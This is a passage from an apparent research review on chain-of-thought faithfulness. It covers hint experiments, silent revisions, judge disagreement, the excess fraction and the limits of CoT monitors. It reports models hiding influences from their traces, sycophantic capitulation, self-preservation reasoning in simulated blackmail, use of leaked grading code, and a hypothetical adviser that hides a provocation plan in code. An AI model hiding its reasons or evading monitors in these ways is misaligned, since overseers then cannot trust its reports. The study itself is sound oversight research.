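Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has minimal effect, and mostly use a score of 0.005 as the cut-off. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. High scores were rare. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 in a small R1-derived model's traces on harder competition problems. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron's traces preserved most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it, so the score seems to track something the model relies on.

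Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one trace, a model calculates that the side of an octagon is 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait" and that it will compute the figure more accurately, and gets 4.14 again. Every step of this check scored below 0.005. In another trace, the model checks a simplified trigonometric expression. Altering the numbers in the check changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion.

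In these examples, the check agreed with the answer, so it had nothing to correct. Zhao and colleagues also looked at cases where they had corrupted the earlier steps and left the check correct, and the model still followed the corrupted steps to a wrong answer. They then took a vector derived from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the model's activations at the check. At best, this led the model to the right answer in about 51% of such cases, so the check had contained the necessary information but the model hadn't been using it.

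### What the score would miss in the Mercury trace

The key sentence in the Mercury trace says that a day lasts about 176 Earth days on Mercury and about 117 on Venus. If an experimenter changes each number by at most three, Mercury's day is still at least 53 Earth days longer, and the argument still supports B. The score would therefore be close to zero even if the model depended entirely on this sentence. Small changes suit maths, where a difference of one in an early line usually alters the result. Arguments about multiple-choice questions more often depend on a comparison or a definition.

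Many sentences in a revision contain no numbers, and Zhao and colleagues' usual method drops these sentences instead of altering them. For CommonsenseQA, they had GPT-5 rewrite the steps. One question asks where someone would find magazines alongside many other printed works. The original step says that bookstores are designed to sell both books and periodicals, and the rewritten one says the same of train stations. Rewriting suits multiple choice much better, but "train station" is also one of the options. If the model then chooses it, it may have followed the argument or only repeated the last option it read.

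Forcing an answer straight after the sentence can also hide the sentence's effect. "Wait, those figures are for one full turn relative to the stars" gives no reason for B, so any effect it has comes from what the model writes next, which a forced answer cuts off. Resampling avoids this problem because the model continues in its own words. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports resampling results for two small R1-derived models, with 100 continuations from each sentence. Sentences in which the model planned or managed uncertainty influenced the final answer more than those in which it calculated or recalled facts. The opening of a revision could therefore look decorative when an answer is forced but important when the continuation is resampled.

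In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) also alter a step and let the model continue. Some of their changes suit multiple-choice questions, such as confidently asserting a wrong option or ruling out the right one. The model may follow the altered step to a wrong answer, notice the error and correct it, or continue as if the step weren't there. An unchanged answer is therefore poor evidence that the model ignored the text, because a model that corrects the error has clearly read the step and still gives the same answer.

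Gemma-2-9B, a non-reasoning model, followed the altered step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Within MMLU, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. In general, the less accurate the model was on a task, the more often the altered text changed its answer. (The split between corrected and ignored errors is much less reliable. When Jia and Mu varied their instructions to the judge, the share of ignored errors among the cases that didn't go wrong ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.)

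Hints probably change answers most easily when a model is unsure, and the written text seems to matter most on those same questions. Unacknowledged revisions may therefore affect the final answer more than the average reasoning step does. The evidence for this is weak, because Jia and Mu wrote the errors themselves and used only questions the model had answered correctly. A small R1-derived model also followed the errors less often than Gemma did.

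### Revisions and accuracy

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined whether revisions make answers more accurate, using traces from eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They marked each point where a model produced a candidate answer, then compared each candidate with the next. Over 90% of the time, the model kept the same answer. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one mostly made up less than 2% of cases. Everything the models wrote after their first candidate raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Similarly, when Cheng and colleagues raised a model's confidence partway through a trace, it proposed about four fewer further answers on average, with little loss of accuracy.

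These averages mainly describe models confirming an answer they already have. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied changes of strategy in the middle of a trace, which are closer to narrated revisions. They trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning on maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour sliding-car puzzles. They collected over a million traces at many stages of training, and GPT-4o identified shifts in 6.31% of them. A shift needed both a cue such as "wait" and a real change of approach, which helps explain why the figure is so low when "Wait" is so common. The answer did not have to change for a shift to count.

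For the smallest model, accuracy was 2.57% in traces with a shift and 16.44% in traces without one. The gap is less striking than it looks. By the paper's own rates, about 83% of the shifted traces came from Rush Hour puzzles, which this model almost never solved with or without a shift. On maths alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces of the same problem and allowed for the randomness of sampling, the gap on maths shrank from about 18 percentage points to about 8. On crosswords, shifted traces were more often correct, but the difference was not statistically significant after the same adjustments. (The paper also tested R1, but gives its shift rate as 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another, so that result is hard to use.)

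Even the 8-point gap doesn't show that the shifts did harm, because a model has more reason to change its approach in a trace that is already going wrong. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, found the opposite pattern when they compared eight traces for each of 250 maths problems. Traces in which the model corrected itself were more accurate than other traces of the same problem, by 27 percentage points for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B and by 8 points for the non-reasoning version. Expressions of doubt made almost no difference to the reasoning version's accuracy.

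The two studies count different things, since fixing a slip in one line counts as self-correction but not as a change of strategy. Nyandwi and colleagues' judge could also see the correct answer, which may have made it more likely to call a successful revision a correction. Both results are correlations, as Nyandwi and colleagues stress about their own.

### Why accuracy is the wrong measure of influence

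d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also made models reconsider. After a model had answered, they asked the same question again with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On maths, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones.

The crossword results are more useful here. Out of 83,200 pairs, the second attempt corrected 5,380 answers and spoiled 5,004. Accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point, even though about one answer in eight went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Most runs used random sampling, so some of these answers would have changed on a second attempt even without the cue.

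The same reasoning applies to a hint, where a change in accuracy does not show whether the revision affected the answer. If the answer key for the Mercury question lists C, a revision that moves the model from C to B lowers accuracy because it changes the answer. If the key lists B, the hinted runs become more accurate, but the revision may have contributed nothing, since the professor's opinion could have raised the share of B answers without the argument about noon.

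*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that reason in their internal activations rather than in written steps. The study counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three consecutive steps and a different, final answer later did the same. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the rest. Every reversal ended on a new answer by definition, but only 52% ended on the correct one.

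### Giving a model its earlier reasoning back

Another way to test the influence of a trace is to replace it with one the same model wrote under different conditions. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) did this in *Talked Out of the Truth* with models that reason about images. They took questions a model had answered correctly and had a user assert a wrong answer, either flatly or with backing such as a claim to be an expert. They tested five forms of pressure on five models, using four sets of questions.

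A panel of language models judged whether the user's claim had corrupted the reasoning. One of the four signs they looked for, "Evidence-Free Reversal", closely resembles an unacknowledged revision. The tested model reaches the correct answer by valid reasoning about the image, then switches to the user's answer without citing new visual evidence. Islam and colleagues don't give a separate rate for this sign.

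The judges did mark where each corrupted trace first went wrong, and expressing doubt or reconsidering was one of five possible starting points. For questions about reading a clock, 86–100% of errors began with a changed reading of the image, depending on the model, which leaves at most 14% for reconsideration. For questions about stereotypes, 64–100% began where the model referred to the user's belief, which leaves at most 36%. The share that began at reconsideration rose for all five models when the user made the claim after the model had answered rather than in the original question. These shares are rough, because agreement on the starting point was fair to moderate, both among human annotators and between them and the judges.

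The reasoning and the answer almost always went wrong together. Each model reasoned soundly and then gave the user's answer in at most 0.5% of its responses. To test whether the reasoning caused the answers, Islam and colleagues took questions on which a model had given in to all five forms of pressure. They replaced the corrupted reasoning with the correct reasoning the same model had written without pressure, kept the user's claim in the prompt, and asked only for a final answer.

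| Model | MathVision answers recovered | PathVQA answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 50.0% of 50 | 22.0% of 50 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 95.6% of 45 | 0% of 5 |
| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 93.9% of 49 | 44.7% of 47 |
| All three | 79.2% of 144 | 31.4% of 102 |

On MathVision, which consists of maths problems with figures, the answer usually followed whatever reasoning was in the model's context. On the PathVQA questions, which ask for a yes or no about a pathology image, the models mostly agreed with the user even when their own correct reasoning was restored. The user's claim must therefore often have affected the answer without going through the trace. The type of question seems to matter a lot, and most hint experiments use questions that require less working out than competition maths.

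The restored reasoning probably also stated or strongly implied the right answer. A model could recover by copying that conclusion, so 79.2% may overstate how much the argument mattered. Cutting the reasoning off before its conclusion would better test the argument's effect.

This is only indirect evidence about silent revisions, because the user's pressure was open and the models sometimes mentioned it in their reasoning. The experiment also replaced whole traces, so it doesn't show whether the point at which a model reconsidered had any effect of its own.

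### Resampling before and after a revision

A more direct test would resample the model from just before and just after the revision, with and without the hint in the prompt. This narrows the transplant experiment by Macar and colleagues to a single passage and adds runs with the hint, which they didn't publish. No published study appears to have run this test on revisions towards a hint. The figures below are invented and show the percentage of continuations that end on the hinted answer, for two questions where that answer is already fairly common without the hint.

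| What the result suggests | Hint, before revision | Hint, after revision | No hint, before revision | No hint, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text carries the effect | 70 | 90 | 25 | 80 |
| The text adds little | 88 | 90 | 25 | 30 |

In the top row, reading the revision raises the unhinted rate by 55 percentage points. The hint makes a difference of 45 points before the revision but only 10 after it, because the revision's argument persuades the model almost as well without the hint. In the bottom row, the revision moves the unhinted model by 5 points and the hinted model by 2. The hint still makes a difference of 60 points after the revision, so the model must be relying on the hint in some way that the revision doesn't capture.

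The second cut has to come before any sentence that states the new answer. Otherwise the model may repeat that answer, and both rows would end near 100%.

The experimenter also has to let the model continue from each cut instead of forcing an answer there. When Kang and colleagues stopped traces at a candidate answer and had the model finish its response, it gave a different answer less than 0.5% of the time. They had selected traces in which the same correct answer came up more than six times, so the figure would probably be higher for traces with less consistent answers. Even so, forced answers would probably show a large jump at almost every revision, including those the model was bound to make.

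When the model continues from the point before the revision, it may write much the same revision again. The 70% in the top row already includes those runs, so the rise to 90% understates the revision's effect when the hint is present. Suppose 60 of the 100 hinted continuations repeat the revision, and 54 of those end on the hinted answer. Of the 40 that don't repeat it, 16 end on the hinted answer. The total is still 70, but the useful comparison is between 90% with the revision and 40% without it.

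This matters even more for the bottom row. If 34 of 40 continuations without the argument still reach the hinted answer, the text adds little. But if 95 of the 100 continuations make the argument again, the 88% rate shows almost nothing about what the model would do without it. The argument might be essential when the hint is present even if it has no effect otherwise.

Macar and colleagues dealt with this problem in their study of simulated blackmail. Models in these scenarios often write that their own survival matters most, which looks like a motive. The researchers removed such a sentence and resampled until the idea no longer came back later in the trace. This took only about one to four attempts, and removing the idea hardly changed the models' decisions. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Researchers could use the same procedure to remove the argument about noon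 from a hinted trace and measure how often the model still reaches B.

Like the transplants, the unhinted runs give the model text it might never have written. In the blackmail scenarios, 24–28% of sentences from outside sources or other contexts had no visible effect on the text around them, compared with 11% of sentences the model itself produced at that point. A small rise, such as 25% to 30%, could therefore mean that the argument is weak or that the model doesn't treat it as its own. The rise could also easily be chance, because with 100 continuations at each point, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points. A large rise, such as 25% to 80%, would be much easier to interpret.

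A fairer test would use plain runs in which the model produces the argument on its own, and resample from before and after it. For the Mercury question, probably at most a few plain runs in 100 use the argument to reach B, so an experimenter might need several hundred runs to collect enough.

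## How many unacknowledged revisions a hint causes

Judging by those few plain runs, some of the silent revisions in hinted runs would probably have happened without the hint. To find out how many the hint caused, an experimenter would have to label each trace for whether it narrates a revision to B and whether it acknowledges the hint, then compare the counts with and without the hint. No published study appears to have done this.

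### What existing studies count

Hint experiments count changes between two final answers, whether or not the trace narrates a revision. Young, for example, found 10,276 such changes to the hinted option across twelve models.

A changed answer need not come with a revision at all. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, had a user challenge Qwen3-32B's answers for eight rounds without offering any new evidence. When a correct answer first turned wrong, the trace in that round still concluded the correct answer about half the time on two multiple-choice sets. In one case, the user asks "Are you sure?", the trace works through a question about tonsils and ends on C, and the model then answers D. Anyone comparing only final answers would record a switch, but the trace never moves to D. (The pressure was open and came over several turns, so the share may be quite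 different for planted hints.)

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) combines two of the necessary labels in an "unverbalized adoption rate", the share of answers that follow a preference planted in the prompt and whose traces don't record the decision to do so. If 40% of answers follow the preference and 70% of their traces record the decision, the rate is $0.40\times(1-0.70)=12\%$. The rate doesn't depend on whether the trace first supported a different answer.

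Two other studies look for the change of mind within the trace. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) gave four small reasoning models science questions along with a user's wrong suggestion, then restarted each trace 20 times from every sentence to find sentences that lowered the chance of a correct answer by at least 50 percentage points. In one trace, the model first favours earthquakes and volcanoes, then mentions that a tsunami destroyed a village and leans towards the user's answer, tidal waves. In one of the models, 87% of the traces that ended with the user's answer contained a sentence that caused such a drop, so abrupt turns may be common when a model adopts a user's suggestion. But Duszenko did not separate traces that acknowledged the suggestion from those that did not, and the word "user" was ten times as common in the sentences that caused these drops as in those that committed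 the model to the correct answer.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, did select silent traces. They transplanted 40 of them into plain prompts, using the same R1-derived model as Macar and colleagues. The chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace when the original prompt had included a fabricated clinical claim, and about 72% of the way through when it had simply asserted the answer. A narrated revision could produce such a late rise, but so could any trace that states its conclusion near the end. Linzmayer and Elhadad had no ordinary traces for comparison and didn't label revisions. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro labeled changes of approach within traces but planted no hints.

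### Thirty models and six kinds of hint

The broadest recent evidence on hints comes from the 2026 replication by Redwood Research's automated system. The replication tested ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six open-weight models on questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. Anthropic had written in several 2025 model reports that such tests had stopped working because its newer models hardly followed the hints. A person designed nearly all the replication's experiments, and the system carried them out. The person in charge was about 85% confident that the basic conclusions were accurate.

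The six kinds of hint came from the 2025 Anthropic study. A question counted only if the model's answer without the hint differed from the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never deferred to a user's wrong opinion, but it followed misleading black squares on 24% of eligible questions and followed leaked grading code even more often.

All thirty models followed wrong hints less often than correct ones, but were more likely to acknowledge the wrong hints they followed. The median gap in acknowledgement was 34 percentage points. One plausible reason is that a model following a correct hint can often find a good argument for the answer, so it doesn't need to cite the hint. If so, unacknowledged revisions should be more common when the hint is correct, which is also when a model is most likely to have made the same revision without a hint.

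The replication has several problems, and most of them would also affect a count of silent revisions.

The comparison between correct and wrong hints is uneven, because a model that appears to switch to a correct hint may only be correcting its own wrong answer on a second try. Without any hint, Sonnet 4.5 corrected about 15% of its wrong answers this way and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. When this happens with a correct hint present, there is no influence to acknowledge, but the judge still records a silent switch. Anthropic's 2025 scoring method allows for accidental switches, but it assumes that they spread evenly over the other options, and these self-corrections land mostly on the correct one. When the replication dropped every question that a model ever got right on a re-ask, the median gap fell to 19 points. The samples were also small, as most models had only 14 to 63 usable MMLU questions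 with a correct hint.

The results depend heavily on which model judges the traces. The replication mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, which had to decide whether each trace both mentioned the hint and relied on it. Claude 3 Opus, judging the same R1 traces, found much less acknowledgement. In the trace about the woman refusing insulin, Opus 4.8 counted R1's remarks about the leaked code as acknowledgement, but Claude 3 Opus did not, because the reasoning argues against using the code. Both readings are defensible. Claude 3 Opus was not always stricter, since it accepted a trace with a metadata tag that Opus 4.8 rejected.

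*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how large such differences can be. Judging the same 10,276 cases in three ways gave overall acknowledgement rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a keyword search backed by a panel of models found acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 53.9%. Nearly all the disagreement was about traces that mention the professor without clearly relying on the opinion. The share of silent traces is therefore 2.7% by the first method and 46.1% by the second.

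The replication also failed to reproduce the earlier results for R1. Anthropic had reported that R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. Young's three methods gave 74.8%, 91.6% and 94.8%, and the replication likewise found far more acknowledgement than Anthropic had. The choice of judge may explain part of this, since Claude 3 Opus came close to Anthropic's figure. It can't explain why R1 also followed wrong hints far less often than Anthropic had reported. Running R1 through a second provider gave much the same results, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. (The replication describes Young's study as covering only MMLU, but 198 of its 498 questions came from GPQA-Diamond.)

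For the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models, the judge saw only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out a mention of the hint that was in the full trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 influenced cases with open-weight models, words about the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the text of the answer. Like a summary, an answer is a shorter account that can omit the hint. The replication reports that the GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledge the hints they follow, but we can't tell how much of this is due to the models and how much to the summaries. A summary could also omit the answer that the model first favoured, and the revision would then not be counted.

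### Misleading and helpful hints in logic puzzles

*Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) found an even sharper contrast between wrong and correct hints. It tested R1 on 445 puzzles about the order of objects, such as birds on a branch. Every hint pointed to option A, which was correct in 146 puzzles and wrong in 299. The stronger hint was a "dev note" giving A as the correct answer, and the weaker one was a user's opinion.

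| Hint | Traces that mention it when it is wrong | Traces that mention it when it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's note | 283 of 299 (94.6%) | 2 of 146 (1.4%) |
| User's opinion | 89 of 299 (29.8%) | 6 of 146 (4%) |

These figures cover every response, including those in which the answer stayed the same, so they may make the reporting look more selective than it was. R1 had solved all but one of the puzzles without a hint, so a correct hint could change almost none of its answers. Cornish and Rogers argue that R1 must still have chosen to ignore the hint, and that a faithful trace would report this choice. But R1 may have solved the puzzles as usual without making any such choice.

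There is better evidence that the correct hints had some effect. When A was correct, R1 rechecked its work or considered another arrangement in 62.3% of puzzles without a hint, but in only 45.2% with the developer's note. When the note was wrong, R1 did so in 99.7%. An unmentioned hint can make a model less likely to reconsider an answer it would have given anyway.

The puzzles also provide the closest thing to a count of revisions towards a hint. The wrong note switched R1 from the correct answer to A in 31 cases, and R1 mentioned the note in 30 of them, so at most one could have been a silent revision. In many of these traces, R1 begins with correct reasoning and then searches for a reading of the puzzle that would make A correct. However, these puzzles were easy for R1, and each had a solution that ruled A out. A silent revision is probably much easier when there is a plausible argument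 for the hinted answer, as in the Mercury question.

### The excess fraction

Suppose an experimenter has labelled every trace for the Mercury question. Of the 60 hinted runs that end on B, 16 get there through a revision that never acknowledges the professor. Of the five plain runs that end on B, four get there through a revision (which is silent by default, since the prompt doesn't mention a professor). Write $p_1$ for the rate of silent revisions to B with the hint and $p_0$ for the rate without it. The excess fraction, a measure borrowed from epidemiology, is

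$$R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}=\frac{0.16-0.04}{0.16}=0.75$$

If these are the true rates, the hint caused at least 75% of the silent revisions in the hinted runs. Without the hint, only four runs in 100 would have contained a revision to B. Even if all four are among the 16 with silent revisions, the other twelve revisions would not have happened without the hint.

The calculation assumes that the two sets of runs use the same model, sampling settings and judge, and differ only in the hint. Under that assumption, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Be Monitored* that the bound holds even if the hint prevents some revisions as well as causing others. Hints may well prevent some, since Macar and colleagues found fewer uses of "Wait" in hinted traces. If the professor's opinion prevented all four revisions that would have happened without it, it caused all 16 that did happen. The share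 of revisions caused by the hint is therefore between 75% and 100%.

For the same reason, a hint may have had an effect even if the excess fraction is zero. If four of 100 runs with the hint and four of 100 runs without it contained a silent revision to B, the hint could still have caused four revisions and prevented four others.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption in terms of influence: a model given the hint reaches the outcome independently of it no more often than it would without the hint. In the paper's example, a model always makes the right diagnosis when it has a certain laboratory value and half the time when it doesn't. The excess fraction is 50%, but the model might have relied on the value every time it was available. If any such reliance counts as influence, the professor could have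 influenced all 16 revisions even if four would have happened anyway.

They also apply the measure to real answers, though not to revisions. When Qwen3-8B correctly diagnosed thyroid disease, the patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of the answers on average, in the cases where it had a measurable effect. The traces almost never presented it as a reason. (Some monitoring scores use the same fraction.)

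The excess fraction for one outcome can't be applied to another. For all B answers to the Mercury question, it is $(60-5)/60\approx 92\%$. Using that figure for silent revisions would overstate the share caused by the hint, because most of the hinted B answers don't involve a silent revision, but four of the five plain ones do. So the switch rates researchers have published can't replace the missing count.

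The result also depends on the judge. If a more lenient judge found that eight of the 16 traces acknowledged the professor, the excess fraction would fall to $(8-4)/8=50\%$. 100 runs of each prompt are also too few for a precise estimate. With counts of 16 and 4, an approximate 95% confidence interval for $R$ runs from 28% to 91%. With 1,000 runs of each prompt and the same rates, it would run from about 65% to 82%.

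### Which twelve?

Even with exact rates, nobody could tell which 12 of the 16 revisions the hint caused. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) likewise notes that we can't tell whether the cue caused a single answer or whether that answer would have occurred anyway.

Bürger and colleagues explain that if a revision disappears when a hinted run is repeated without the hint, using the same random seed, this doesn't show that the hint caused it. Adding or removing a sentence slightly changes the probabilities of later tokens, even if the model treats that sentence as irrelevant. One different token early on can then change the rest of the trace. Always taking the most likely token removes the randomness but doesn't solve the problem, because a small change in the prompt can still change which token is most likely.

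Two seeds can produce identical hinted traces. Without the hint, one seed might lead to C and the other to a revision to B. The first trace would then count as hint-driven under the test and the second would not, although their texts are the same. Under Fu and colleagues' definition, each run has a definite but unobserved outcome without the hint. But that outcome depends on how one matches the random choices in the two prompts, and different matchings could put the number of hint-driven revisions anywhere from 12 to 16. There may be no fact about which 12 revisions are hint-driven that is independent of the matching.

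Sorting the traces by the argument they use can still narrow the question. Suppose that ten of the 16 hinted revisions rely on an argument that never appears in the plain runs, while the other six and all four plain revisions rely on the argument about noon. The excess fraction is then 100% for the first argument and $(6-4)/6\approx 33\%$ for the second. If a trace uses the first argument, the hint very probably caused it to use that argument, although the same run might have reached B through the argument about noon without the hint. The counts are much weaker evidence that the hint caused a trace to use the argument about noon, even though the hint was in its prompt.

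## What a monitor can infer from a revision

A monitor usually has the trace from only one run. From the Mercury trace, it might draw three conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence: that the model was unsure between Venus and Mercury, that the argument about noon made the model switch to B, and that nothing else contributed to the switch.

A monitor can establish that the model was unsure only by finding out which answers it leaned towards just before "Wait", using forced answers, a probe or repeated continuations. The word itself is only a fair sign of doubt, since about 15% of R1's revision points on MMLU came in traces where the readings from Boppana and colleagues' probe stayed steady throughout. Showing that the argument about noon influenced the model's answer requires removing or changing the argument and checking what the model then answers. Ruling out other influences requires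 comparing runs with and without each candidate, but a monitor reading an ordinary prompt rarely has a complete list of candidates.

It is tempting to treat silence as a substitute for that comparison: the trace doesn't mention the professor, so the professor probably played no part. How much silence is worth depends on how often the model acknowledges an influence when there is one. Suppose a monitor starts out thinking it equally likely that the hint did or didn't cause a revision, and that the model never credits a hint that played no part. If the model credits 60% of the hints that did, silence lowers the probability that the hint was responsible from 50% to

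$$\frac{0.5\times 0.4}{0.5\times 0.4+0.5}\approx 29\%.$$

If the model acknowledges only 5% of the hints it follows, a trace that mentions no hint lowers the probability that the model followed one only slightly, from about 50% to 49%. A monitor therefore needs to know how often the model acknowledges the kind of influence being monitored.

### When the model can't answer without its trace

We might expect high acknowledgement rates when a model needs its trace to reach the answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring works when the model can't reach the answer without writing out its reasoning, and fails when the trace justifies an answer the model already has. Bürger and colleagues think this conflates several kinds of need. They distinguish four levels, each including the requirements of the one before. The last column shows how the levels apply to the Mercury question.

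| Level | What the model needs the trace for | Mercury example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model can answer B at once because the professor said so |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model must work out the day lengths in writing, but can add the professor's opinion separately |
| 2 | Processing the influence as well | The professor's opinion works by tilting the written reasoning itself |
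| 3.m | At least *m* consecutive forward passes spent mainly on the influence | The professor's opinion is in code, and the model has to decipher it |

The test for Level 1 omits the trace, adds "The final answer is:" after the prompt and measures the probability of the answer in question. If that probability is below 1%, the trace counts as necessary. In that case, the model can't have chosen the answer before it began writing the trace, but it could have chosen it a few sentences in.

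They then compare how often traces present an influence as a reason, $\pi$, with the excess fraction $R$, the smallest share of the answers that the influence can have affected:

$$M=\min\left(1,\frac{\pi}{R}\right)$$

In the Mercury example, 60 hinted runs end on B, and the hint accounts for at least 55 of them. If the model credits the professor in 33 of the 60 traces, the monitorability score is $33/55=0.6$. Any score below 1 means that the model acknowledged the influence too rarely. A score of 1 doesn't establish that the model reports its influences accurately, because a model that cited every detail of its prompt as a reason would also score 1.

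The most striking results come from the thyroid diagnoses, where Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten conditions using up to 22 details about a patient, such as age, sex and laboratory values. Bürger and colleagues deleted one detail at a time and compared large samples of traces with and without it. A language model judged whether each trace used the detail in its reasoning. Repeating the detail didn't count, since models often begin by restating the whole record. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a clinical field called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%, averaged over cases where deleting the detail lowered the rate of correct answers by more than eight percentage points. The traces almost never gave either detail as a reason, even for patients whose diagnosis the model couldn't reach without a trace.

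Bürger and colleagues tested whether sex affected the answer only after the trace was written. They took traces that the model had written without the detail and held the text and stored activations fixed. They then put the detail back into the prompt and forced an answer at the point where the model had settled on one. This reproduced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the writing of the trace, which puts these failures at Level 2 or above.

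So a monitor can't infer from a model's need for a trace that the trace includes what led the model to write it. The need shows that the text affects the answer, but an acknowledgement would have to describe how the prompt affected the text. Even if the model could never reach B without writing out the argument about noon, it could still have written that argument because of the professor's opinion.

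Bürger and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the missing acknowledgements: a detail may subtly bias the reasoning, the model may use it implicitly, or the model may reason about it internally without writing it down. Implicit use could be innocent. For example, normal ranges for some laboratory values may differ between men and women, and a model might apply the right range without saying so, as a doctor might. But a monitor looking for effects of a patient's sex would still miss this one.

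Planted hints are harder to study this way because a hint names an answer that the model can repeat. Too few of Qwen3-8B's hinted questions passed the 1% test to give a score. Two other small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, had enough questions on which they gave the hinted answer with a trace but almost never without one. Their scores were still below 1. An answer chosen before the trace can't explain those cases, which fit the nudging account better. The experiment doesn't show how many of the traces contained a revision.

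### Looking for a flaw in the argument

A monitor with no list of influences could still look for bad reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues tried this informally with traces in which their 14-billion-parameter model had followed a professor's hint to a wrong answer. They hoped that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could find the flaw, which would have suggested that weak models can check strong ones, but it consistently found nothing wrong. Frontier models often agreed with the flawed reasoning when they read it, even though they could easily answer the same questions on their own.

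They don't give rates for these tests, and newer models might do better. But better models won't remove one limit of searching for flaws. The only false statement in the Mercury trace is that the model went by the wording alone, and a monitor can't tell that this is false by checking the argument.

Bogdan and colleagues did somewhat better with a classifier that used only the frequency of single words. It separated hinted from plain traces with 65–75% accuracy, depending on the set-up; guessing would give 50% if the two kinds were equally common. This shows that hints have a statistical effect on the text, but the accuracy is far too low for judging a single trace. The classifier also detects only whether the prompt contained a hint, not whether the hint changed the answer.

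### What a silent influence can't easily do

Bogdan and colleagues offer some reassurance in reply, arguing that a silent bias has to work within single forward passes, which can tilt a choice between two arguments but can't work out a complicated plan.

They imagine a model that advises the US government and secretly wants to provoke conflicts with other countries. It could favour a tariff in one answer and a military exercise in another, and over many decisions these small biases might do damage. To find the most effective sequence of provocations, however, it would probably have to reason in writing, where a monitor could see it. It might still hide the plan in a code, or in reasoning that also serves the official task. If a monitor finds no sign of a plan, that is therefore some evidence that there is no plan, but much weaker evidence that the answers are unbiased.

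METR makes a similar argument and has tested part of it. It took maths problems that three models from 2025 had failed in all ten attempts, and gave them to the models again with clues to the answers. If a model then answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue. Many clues took some working out. One was a software change log that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

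METR also used a 1% cut-off, but applied it to the clue. A clue counted as needing a trace if the model, when asked which answer the clue indicated, was right no more than 1% of the time without writing out its reasoning. Among 21,272 traces with such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed its work on it. This is compatible with the thyroid results, because METR's models had to spend steps deciphering the clue, as in Level 3.m, whereas a patient's sex needs no deciphering. Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to become visible once it requires enough consecutive steps.

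The METR standard is also more lenient than the usual one for hints. In one of its invented examples, a model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, and that it now wonders what 16 plus 7 is. This trace passes because it includes all the steps, even though the source it gives is false. It would at least show a monitor that the answer came from an odd source.

A professor's opinion is one of the simplest clues. All three models understood it without a reasoning trace, and models often didn't mention such clues. METR used OpenAI's o3 as a detector, giving it the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the prompt, and asking it to judge whether the model had really solved the problem. Across all clues, o3 caught 99.3% of the traces that used one and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It caught about 99% even for the easiest clues.

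The detector probably did so well because a real solution to a very hard problem leaves a long derivation, so an answer without one is suspicious. In the Mercury case, one sentence about noon is a complete argument for B, so the lack of a longer derivation isn't suspicious. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, which may have made them mention clues more often. Its results did hold up under modest attempts to make models hide their reasoning. Even a detector this good raises many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If one trace in 100 used a clue, only about a fifth of the traces it flagged would be real cases.

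### Revision as a warning sign

If a monitor can infer little from a trace's failure to mention a hint, perhaps it should treat the revision itself as suspicious. The best evidence for this comes from *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık et al., 2026), which tested five open-weight models on 500 medical questions. Models gave in to a simulated user's false claim 2.53% of the time when it was part of the original question and 6.99% of the time when it came after they had answered correctly.

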